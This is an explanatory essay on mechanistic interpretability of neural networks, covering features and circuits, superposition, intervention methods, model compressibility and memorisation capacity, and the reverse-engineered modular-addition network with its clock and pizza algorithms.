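# Understanding the Internals of Large Neural Networks: Features, Circuits and Compact Summaries

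## What is inside a trained Transformer, and what would count as understanding it?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A large language model starts as a huge collection of random numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, so its developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, even though they can inspect every number in it.

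Researchers have tried to understand trained networks in two broad ways. Most break the network into meaningful parts and trace how those parts affect each other. Others look for a much shorter description of the whole network, such as a program, a proof, or even the code that trained it. Both approaches have had successes in very small networks. It is harder to say how much carries over to the models people use, and it helps to know first what the parts are.

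### The parts of a Transformer

Nearly all large language models are Transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A Transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers still study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it is small and freely available. It has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

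A layer has two components. The first is a set of attention heads, which carry information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, averages information from them using those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. This is how a name at the start of a paragraph can affect a prediction at its end. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

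The second component is the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Its units are neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. A neuron multiplies the residual stream *x* by a fixed input vector, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and gets a single number, its activation *a*(*x*). It then adds that number times a fixed output vector *v* to the residual stream. So the whole MLP layer adds, apart from a constant,

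*a*₁(*x*)·*v*₁ + *a*₂(*x*)·*v*₂ + … + *a*₃₀₇₂(*x*)·*v*₃₀₇₂

A neuron always moves a token's vector along the same direction, *v*, and its activation determines how far. If the activation is 3 on one token and 0 on the next, the neuron moves the first token's vector three units along *v* and leaves the second unchanged.

The input and output vectors are weights, which stay fixed after training sets them. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input. The weights determine what the network would do on any input, while a record of activations covers only the inputs someone has run through the network.

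### Features, circuits and the claims of 2020

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, went through the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and put forward three claims, which they themselves labelled speculative:

1. The basic units of neural networks are features, and features correspond to directions.
2. Weights link features together into circuits, which people can study and understand.
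3. Similar features and circuits turn up in different networks trained on different tasks.

A direction here is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, the simplest being a single neuron. A feature is a number that depends on the input, and a meaningful feature responds to something a person can put into words, like a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a subgraph of the network made up of some features and the weights between them. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining features for wheels at the bottom of an image patch with features for windows at the top.

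The best-supported feature was the curve detector. Olah and colleagues generated images that most strongly activate the curve-detecting neurons, and the images showed curves. They also checked which photographs activated the neurons, tested them on artificial curves and rotated pictures, and traced their inputs and where their outputs go. Finally, they set the weights by hand according to their own account of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the learned detectors. This check is probably the most convincing, since a wrong account would be unlikely to produce a working copy. However, they also found many smaller weights whose role they couldn't explain.

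The evidence for the third claim was thinner, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors, and detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four families of image model. If the same features recur in other models too, researchers can build up a catalogue and reuse it; otherwise they will have to start over with each important new model.

InceptionV1 itself posed a problem for the first claim. One of its neurons responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the images that activate it most show no common element that would explain the mixture. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to interpret, because when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

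The car circuit is a clue to how such neurons arise. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, and in the next the car feature is spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish which of the two activated a shared neuron.

### Five features in two dimensions

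Superposition, more exactly, is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show it happening. The input *x* is a list of made-up features, each of them usually zero and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then tries to rebuild it as

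*x*′ = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and *b* is a list of constants called biases. Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training penalises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is.

The network had to store five features in two dimensions, which have room for only two perpendicular directions. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network gave those directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. When all five were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

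It's worth working through why this succeeds. Number the corners 1 to 5 in order, give each direction a length of 1.203, and set every bias to −0.447. (These values are picked by hand to make the arithmetic clean. A trained network settles on somewhat different ones, because it also has to handle values below 1.) Suppose feature 1 is active at 1. Its own readout is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours on the pentagon pick up 0.447 of interference, which the bias cancels. The two far corners get negative numbers, which the ReLU removes. Recovery is perfect. Other inputs come out worse:

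| Active features | True values | Values the network returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1, fully | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, at half strength | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that were present and returns one that was absent. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs. At 50%, this would happen on 81% of inputs and the scheme would be useless. Sparsity and the ReLU together therefore make superposition useful. As Elhage and colleagues explain, interference in a purely linear network always at least cancels the benefit of the extra features, so such a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

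The example also produces polysemantic units. Suppose the first of the two stored numbers is treated as a neuron, and feature 1 points along its axis. All five features then change its value. Of the other four, two raise it a little and two lower it a lot. Someone who studied only that number would see it respond to five unrelated things, even though the network as a whole has a tidy structure.

The effect is stronger in spaces with more than two dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so the residual stream of a large model could in principle hold far more features than its thousands of dimensions. The stream's individual coordinates aren't special, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. But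 in an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and stress that it doesn't guarantee this alignment.

"Toy Models of Superposition" says it is very unclear which of its results would generalise to real networks, and suggests that the neat geometry in its toy models may be partly a quirk of the set-up. Researchers still dispute how far superposition explains the neurons of real language models. The hypothesis has nevertheless shaped the field, and it is the main motivation for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate overlapping features.

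### Interfering with the parts

Looking at what activates a neuron gives only correlations, so researchers intervene on a part of the network to find out what it causes. Three interventions are common.

Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model then fails at some task, the part probably mattered for that task. But other parts may compensate for the loss, making an important part look unimportant. An activation of zero may also be so unusual that the model fails for reasons unrelated to what the part normally does.

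Activation patching is more precise. A researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", then reruns the second while replacing one activation with its value from the first. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for each part of the model shows which parts carry the difference between the two prompts through to the prediction.

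Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more polite. If this works, it shows that the vector's direction can influence the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering, since many directions will change the output in some way if the added vector is large enough.

### From 15 weights to 2.8 trillion

The pentagon network has ten numbers in *W* and five biases, so a person can check all of it on paper. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. The largest open models, whose weights anyone can download, are more than ten thousand times bigger than GPT-2 small. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a total of 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot announced the model in July 2026 as the first open model of that size. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December,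 has 1.1 trillion (Shivam, 2026, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*).

All of these are mixture-of-experts models. They replace the single MLP in most or all layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. According to Kimi's model card, K3 has 896 experts in a layer and uses 16 per token, plus two that run on every token. Each expert has 3,072 hidden units, as many as a whole MLP layer of GPT-2 small. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, describes a similar design with 384 routed experts per layer. The neuron counts below come from multiplying these figures.

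| | Pentagon network | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15 | 124 million | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights active per token | 15 | 124 million | 49 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | – | 12 | 61 | 93 |
| MLP neurons | – | 36,864 | about 72 million | about 250 million |

DeepSeek-V4 differs from GPT-2 small in structure as well as size. It keeps four parallel copies of the residual stream and remixes them at every layer, in proportions that depend on the input. In GPT-2 small, whatever a neuron adds to the stream stays there until something else cancels it. Researchers rely on this when they trace an output back to its sources, and remixing adds steps to the tracing. Most of what an attention head in DeepSeek-V4 attends to is compressed summaries, each of 4 or 128 tokens' worth of text, and only the most recent 128 tokens are also available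 individually, so findings about which word a head attends to don't directly apply.

### Five tests for an explanation

An explanation that looks excellent in a toy network can fall short in a large one for several reasons, so it makes sense to test for each one separately.

1. **Coverage.** How much of the network, and how many of its inputs, does the explanation account for? Olah and colleagues were open about the trade here: statements about circuits can be rigorous because they concern tiny pieces of a model. A perfect account of curve detectors leaves most of InceptionV1 unexplained, and a circuit that researchers found with one sentence template may not hold for other sentences.

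2. **Faithfulness.** Does the explanation match what the network actually computes? A plausible story is easy to come by. The usual check is to put the explanation's version of a part in place of the real one and measure how much worse the model gets.

3. **Length.** An explanation as long as the weights is just another copy of the network. Give each of Kimi K3's neurons a 20-word label and the labels alone run to about 5 billion words, before anyone has described a single connection. Shortening usually means leaving things out, which then costs coverage or faithfulness.

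4. **Cost in labour and computing.** At one minute per neuron, a person could look at every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small in about 15 working weeks. Kimi K3 would take around 2,100 years of full-time work. Language models can do the labelling instead, but then the computing bill and the quality of the labels become the problem.

5. **Prediction and control.** Someone who has the explanation should be able to forecast what the model will do on new inputs, or what will change after an edit to the weights. The fair comparison is with someone who has only watched the model's inputs and outputs, because ordinary testing already predicts a good deal.

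## Can a trained network be summarised in a short piece of code?

The shortest description anyone has proposed for a trained network is the program that trained it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made the case for it. They were writing for neuroscientists, whom they wanted to study how brains learn rather than what individual neurons respond to, but most of their argument is about artificial networks. It goes roughly like this:

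1. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines of code. People understand those lines and teach them to students.
2. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, yet nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.
3. So complete information isn't enough for understanding. A description also has to be compact.
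4. A network that copes with a complicated world has to absorb much of the complication, so no compact description of it will perform as well as the network does.
5. What people can understand is the architecture, the objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) and the learning rule.

They acknowledged that someone might one day find an intermediate language in which people can write a good object recogniser without training it, but nobody had one in 2019.

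### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Two games illustrate the fourth step. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁸ possible games, and nobody knows a short set of rules for playing it well. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules for good play in Go as heavy-tailed, meaning that however many a player has learned, the rest still add a lot. Writers of Go manuals have long tried to distil the game and have mostly failed.

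Recognising objects is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns and children hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. None of this follows from a general principle, and people know similar things about thousands of other categories.

A short program can play Go perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game and picking the best move, but in practice it would never finish. As far as anyone knows, no short program can play perfectly in a reasonable time. Training code has a milder form of the same problem, since no one can use it to find out how the network handles a particular photograph without first running the whole training process.

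The fourth step also rules out less than it seems to, because it is about descriptions that could replace the network. Someone who wants to know how a model continues a repeated phrase doesn't need one. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a lossy description could be useful for something like eye movements. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which makes a more recent version of the argument, is more critical of such descriptions. It contrasts a model of several terabytes with an explanation of about a paragraph, and warns that a summary leaves out the edge cases, where risks often arise.

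*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that it is too early to worry about how long a summary would be. Bushnaq compares his puzzlement over how GPT-4 can talk with that of a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla. The scholar needs the basic idea of how such a thing could move at all, not a list of every plate and cable, and that idea might be short even though the blueprint is long. This seems right about what people currently lack, but it leaves open whether the basic idea would be enough to predict what a particular model will do.

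### What the 100 lines leave out

The training code is short because it doesn't include the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) makes this objection, calling the dataset the "undeniably non-compact" part of deep learning. Lillicrap and Kording concede this. They divide the description into compact principles and incompressible data, and hope to understand how the principles turn the data into a working network.

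Training code reproduces a network only when combined with the random starting point and the training data, and the data can be far larger than the network. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Llama 3 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts), trained on 15 trillion tokens. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 16 gigabytes. At two bytes per token, which is a low estimate, the data take up 30 terabytes. A description that reproduces this network would therefore include a dataset nearly 1,900 times as large as the network, which makes it a much worse summary than the weights.

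However, most of the training data may leave little trace in the network, so the network's content may be small. That depends on how much a network can store, which researchers have measured.

### How many bits a parameter holds

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university and other details at random, so they knew how much information there was to learn. A birth city picked from 200, for example, carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. They used how well a model predicted these details to calculate the minimum information it must have stored. After enough training, models of many sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per parameter.

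"Enough" meant that each fact appeared 1,000 times, in varied wording. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model stored only a twentieth as much information from useful facts seen 100 times as it did without the junk. Starting each useful passage with a special marker, like a website's name, reduced that loss from 20-fold to 2-fold.

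Morris and colleagues used data with no meaning at all. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then carries 11 bits and a string 704. A model that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048. If it comes to predict a token with near certainty, it has stored those 11 bits. Summing over the dataset gives

bits memorised = bits in the dataset − bits needed to encode the dataset using the model's predictions

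As Morris and colleagues added strings, this total rose and then levelled off. The plateau was proportional to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

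The two results are compatible because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can use, for instance to answer questions, while Morris and colleagues counted raw storage. Other differences in set-up also matter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which small Transformers memorised random labels, and the slope was only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Now take a model with 8 billion parameters, and suppose the training code is 100 lines of 50 characters, or 5 kilobytes.

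| What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | Storage at 8 billion parameters | Multiple of the code's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.8 | 0.8 GB | 160,000 |
| Invented biographies | 2 | 2 GB | 400,000 |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 720,000 |

Real training code is longer than this and uses large software libraries. But even 100 megabytes of code would be a small fraction of the storage listed in any row, and it would contain nothing about balloons.

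The table's last row is a long extrapolation, because it assumes that the ratio Morris and colleagues measured in models of up to 20 million parameters holds at 400 times that size. All three rows give a capacity, the most a model of that kind could hold. A model trained on web text may not fill its capacity, since many facts appear online far fewer than 1,000 times, often surrounded by junk. The experiments also used data that were incompressible by design, whereas real text has patterns. Morris and colleagues found that once a model's capacity is full, it starts to replace memorised detail with reusable patterns. The table therefore doesn't prove that any particular model contains gigabytes of irreducible detail, though a model that can answer obscure questions on most subjects has to store the answers somewhere.

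### Facts and procedures

Some of what a model learns should compress well. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the value of 2¹⁰⁰. It could store the 31-digit answer or learn to multiply, which would also cover any number of other cases. The rules of multiplication fit in a paragraph. But the year a particular museum opened doesn't follow from any rule, so the model has to store it. If it could be any of 500 years, that takes about 9 bits, and each additional museum takes about 9 more.

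Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether better training recipes get round this. He wrote 1,400 factual questions, from easy to very obscure, and left out any that a model could answer by reasoning. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. The release date made almost no difference. On general benchmarks, newer models match older ones that have far more parameters, and Li calculated that the same trend would have raised scores on his questions by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed size. The measured rise was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

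For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active per token. Facts are apparently stored in experts that are inactive for most tokens.

This suggests that a sensible summary of a language model would leave out the facts, as a description of a search engine leaves out its index, and try to describe the procedures compactly. Researchers have extracted short programs from some very small networks, so this is at least sometimes possible. However, playing Go is a skill rather than a list of facts, and it still has no known short description that runs quickly. A smaller model is also not necessarily simpler, since a skill that now fits into a tenth of the parameters may still involve a billion of them.

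### The same recipe can teach different things

Someone who has both the code and the data still doesn't know which mechanism the network learned, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data at random. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and changing it can change what the network learns.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, and replaced the weights of its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They made 80 copies this way, each with a different seed, and trained them further on the same mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because its members never learned to answer in the required format. The other scored at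 least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large all scored in the higher group.

Full training runs also vary. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved many intermediate versions, called checkpoints. The study compared ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on a task that required copying from earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, but at different points in training. The ability appeared abruptly, together with attention patterns that fetch the right earlier token. Inserting those patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump gave the model most of the ability. So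 the checkpoint had lacked a particular mechanism, which nobody could have found by reading the training code.

Changing the data has a similar effect. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained Transformers on sequences from a set of simple random processes. The number of processes determined whether the network memorised them or learned a method that worked on new ones, and the network used different circuits for memorising and for the general method.

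*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes the hypothesis that training tends to split a single concept into several redundant mechanisms, each used in different contexts and tangled with unrelated ones. Such a network could score as well as one with a single, separate mechanism for each concept, so good performance also doesn't show whether a network can be summarised in a short piece of code.

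In both seed studies, larger models acquired the ability more reliably, so the random seed may matter most for skills a model can only just learn. Today's largest models presumably have such skills too, but hardly anyone can afford to train one ten times to find them.

### Watching the structure form

Lillicrap and Kording could reply that reading the recipe is not enough and that researchers should watch it being carried out. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra argued for this in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She compares examining only the finished model, as most researchers do, to doing biology without evolution. A structure in the finished model may be a leftover that no longer does anything. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class,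 such as cats. The classifiers got better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential.

Timing can also support an explanation. If a structure produces an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. Saphra and her colleagues saw this in one kind of language model, which improved rapidly at difficult grammar straight after an internal structure formed.

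In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the training of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. For many tokens, they estimated how strongly the prediction depended on each of the 16 attention heads, which gave 16 numbers per token. At several points in training, they plotted the tokens on a flat map, placing tokens with similar numbers close together. After 900 steps the map showed little organisation. Later, word endings, numbers and repeated phrases moved into separate regions as the heads specialised. The induction circuit, a set of heads that continues repeated text, had formed by step 17,500 of about 50,000. The maps also showed an unexpected structure involved in counting spaces. Three other seeds gave very similar maps, so development was quite repeatable, at least for this model.

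*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this field developmental interpretability, and among its aims is to find out which stages precede a given mechanism.

Researchers can learn more from training through work of this kind, but it doesn't shorten the explanation. A history of every circuit is longer than a list of the circuits, and researchers need a way to recognise a circuit before they can date it. This work also weakens the first step of the original argument. People understand the 100 lines only in the sense that they know what each line does, and they can't predict what the code will produce. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about fixing this. They point out that researchers can inspect the architecture, data, objective and learning rule, so the obstacle is complexity. But they also say that people still train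 networks mostly by methods found through trial and error. The theory they expect would predict coarse quantities, such as how performance changes with size, and would complement the study of individual mechanisms, much as physics complements biology.

### A small network that generates a larger one

A network can also be trained so that it has a short description. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) took this idea from biology in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. The human genome holds on the order of a billion bits, while a list of the connections in the cortex might need 10¹⁵ bits. The genome can't list every connection, so it must contain rules for making them.

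In their artificial version, every neuron in a large network gets a binary label. A much smaller network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair fills in the whole large network. To train the two together, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated a cycle:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights.
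3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's imperfect copy, and start again.

The large network for reading handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A generator with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, produced a network that scored 94% with no further training. A generator with 613 parameters produced one that scored 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the generator had captured where each weight belongs as well as the overall mix of values. On small colour photographs, a network compressed 92-fold scored 76%, compared with 89% for the uncompressed network. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill when compressed about 3,500-fold.

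These results show that a working network can have a description far shorter than its list of weights, with no training data attached, but not that most networks do. The cycle keeps pushing the large network towards weights that the generator can express, so it produces an unusual, compressible network rather than a summary of one that already exists. The drop in accuracy from 98% to 94% also triples the number of errors, and the extra errors may well be the odd cases that a safety reviewer would care about.

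The storage measurements also suggest that the method won't work on a language model full of facts. If such a model holds 2 bits of facts in each 16-bit parameter, anything beyond 8-fold compression must lose some of them. Existing methods lose facts with less compression than that. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of their trained models to 8 bits without reducing capacity, but at 4 bits it fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

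### Why a shorter network may be no easier to read

The digit-reading generator consists of 1,973 numbers, which would fit on a few printed pages. Someone who studied them would still not know how the network tells a 7 from a 1, because the generator is itself a neural network with unlabelled parts. Lillicrap and Kording made the same point in 2019, noting that researchers had compressed networks that classify photographs to about 100,000 parameters without making them easier for humans to understand.

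If a reader can spot a pattern in a compressed file, a better compressor could have used it to shorten the file further, so a perfectly compressed file looks like random noise. Readable descriptions are deliberately longer than necessary. For example, programmers give variables meaningful names and add comments, and a tool that strips these out makes the program shorter and much harder to follow, without changing what it does.

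Compression can still help if it forces a network to reuse one mechanism instead of using several. Shuvaev and colleagues saw a hint of this in their compressed network, where the main patterns in the weights looked like general-purpose edge detectors. In the uncompressed network, the main patterns looked more like templates for individual digits.

How long a description readers can tolerate depends on who they are and what they want to know. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, say both should be stated before anyone argues about whether a network is intelligible, and add that a model can become more intelligible as people get used to it. An engineer who wants to build a better image classifier can learn a lot from the 100 lines of code, but an auditor who wants to know why a particular model refused a loan application would learn almost nothing from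 them. The auditor would do better with a longer description that has named parts and claims that can be checked against the network.

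## Has any network been explained completely, and how long does the explanation have to be?

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to explain a whole Transformer. The researchers trained the network only on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They then worked out from the weights how the network gets its answers, and said they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm.

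The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 227,000 weights. Its input is two numbers between 0 and 112 followed by an equals sign, and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network uses trigonometry to find the answer, whereas a programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total were 113 or more.

### Addition by rotation

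People do modular addition whenever they read a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because each number corresponds to an angle, adding numbers means adding angles, and full turns drop out. The network does the same on a circle with 113 positions. For two inputs *a* and *b*, and with *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, it goes through these steps:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, represents *a* as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* likewise.
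2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, for example cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This has its highest possible value, 1, when *c* is correct.
4. The network does all this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

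The last step is needed because a single circle barely separates the answers. For 100 + 20, using *k* = 14 alone, the correct answer 7 scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. If all five values of *k* count equally, 7 scores 5, 15 scores 1.4, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 23 and 104, each score 2.6.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. Nanda and colleagues therefore used the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the embedding, and the rest of the network made little use of one of those six.

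They then looked at the matrix of weights that leads from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. The cosines and sines of *a* + *b* that step 2 calls for explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along those directions. Most single neurons were also fairly simple. For 433 of the 512, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

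All of this could be true of a network that gets its answers another way, so they also intervened. The table gives the loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 3% higher |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 50% lower |
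| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 70% lower |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27, worse than guessing |

The network performed slightly better when Nanda and colleagues deleted everything their explanation did not cover. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because it means the deleted parts were not helping.

The explanation also accounted for grokking, in which networks like this one first memorise their training examples and answer new ones badly, then suddenly get nearly everything right. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the rotation method developed steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while test results hardly changed. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. According to *Understanding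 AI from the Inside*, researchers have demonstrated this sort of tracking most completely for grokking. Later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, and correctly predicted that a network can also lose its general method.

"Fully" is a slight overstatement, though. The formulas don't fit 79 of the neurons well, and step 2 doesn't explain how the MLP multiplies cosines when its neurons can only add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero.

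### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that similar networks often use another method. In Nanda's version, the "clock", the network multiplies its way to the angle of the sum. In the "pizza" version it averages the two points on the circle, which gives the midpoint of the line between them. Seen from the centre, this midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite. Doubling the angle gives the right result in both cases. The score for an answer *c* then becomes

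|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the same as before. The first is new and detectable, because it makes the scores depend on how far apart *a* and *b* are. If *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and that circle gives no information. The networks compensate by running several imperfect copies of the method at different frequencies. Changing the width of the network or the strength of its attention can switch it abruptly from one method to the other.

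*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that *The Clock and the Pizza* established the doubling by listing the MLP's output for every input, and it explains how the doubling arises. Each neuron contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. The sum over neurons approximates the area under the whole curve, which works out to the formula with the doubled angle.

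More recent papers give reasons to doubt that there are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of circuits by studying all the neurons behind a representation as one group, and concluded that clock and pizza networks implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what the networks have in common. Each neuron responds to roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, so each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates. The sets from different groups overlap most at the right answer. This is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way to recover a number from its remainders. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies from 2022 to 2025 that all found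 numbers arranged in a circle.

Nobody seriously disputes the circles, and the remaining disagreement is largely about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. That detail can matter. Finding the sums that a network answers with the least confidence requires the extra factor in the pizza formula, which the more abstract account omits. Researchers were still arguing about this three years later, even though the task itself fits into one short line of Python, (a + b) % 113.

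### From networks to Python

That line describes the network's answers but not how it gets them. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to extract code that describes both, with no human in the loop. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a memory called the hidden state. It has four stages:

1. Search for the smallest network that does the task perfectly.
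2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. Sort the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find the shortest formulas that turn the old label and the next input into the new label, and print them as Python.

For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, just enough to represent two bits. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. The resulting program is the addition method children learn at school, and Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that it works for binary numbers of any length.

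MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess a program from examples, solved 30 but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. That comparison dates from January 2024 and doesn't cover current language models. A language model that guesses a correct program has explained the task without explaining how the network performs it.

The second stage made the programs much easier to read. For the task of adding the last five numbers, MIPS without it produced a correct program that shuffles constants such as 198, 472 and 483 between five variables. With it, MIPS produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs are about 15 lines long, so a short and perfectly faithful program can still be very hard to understand.

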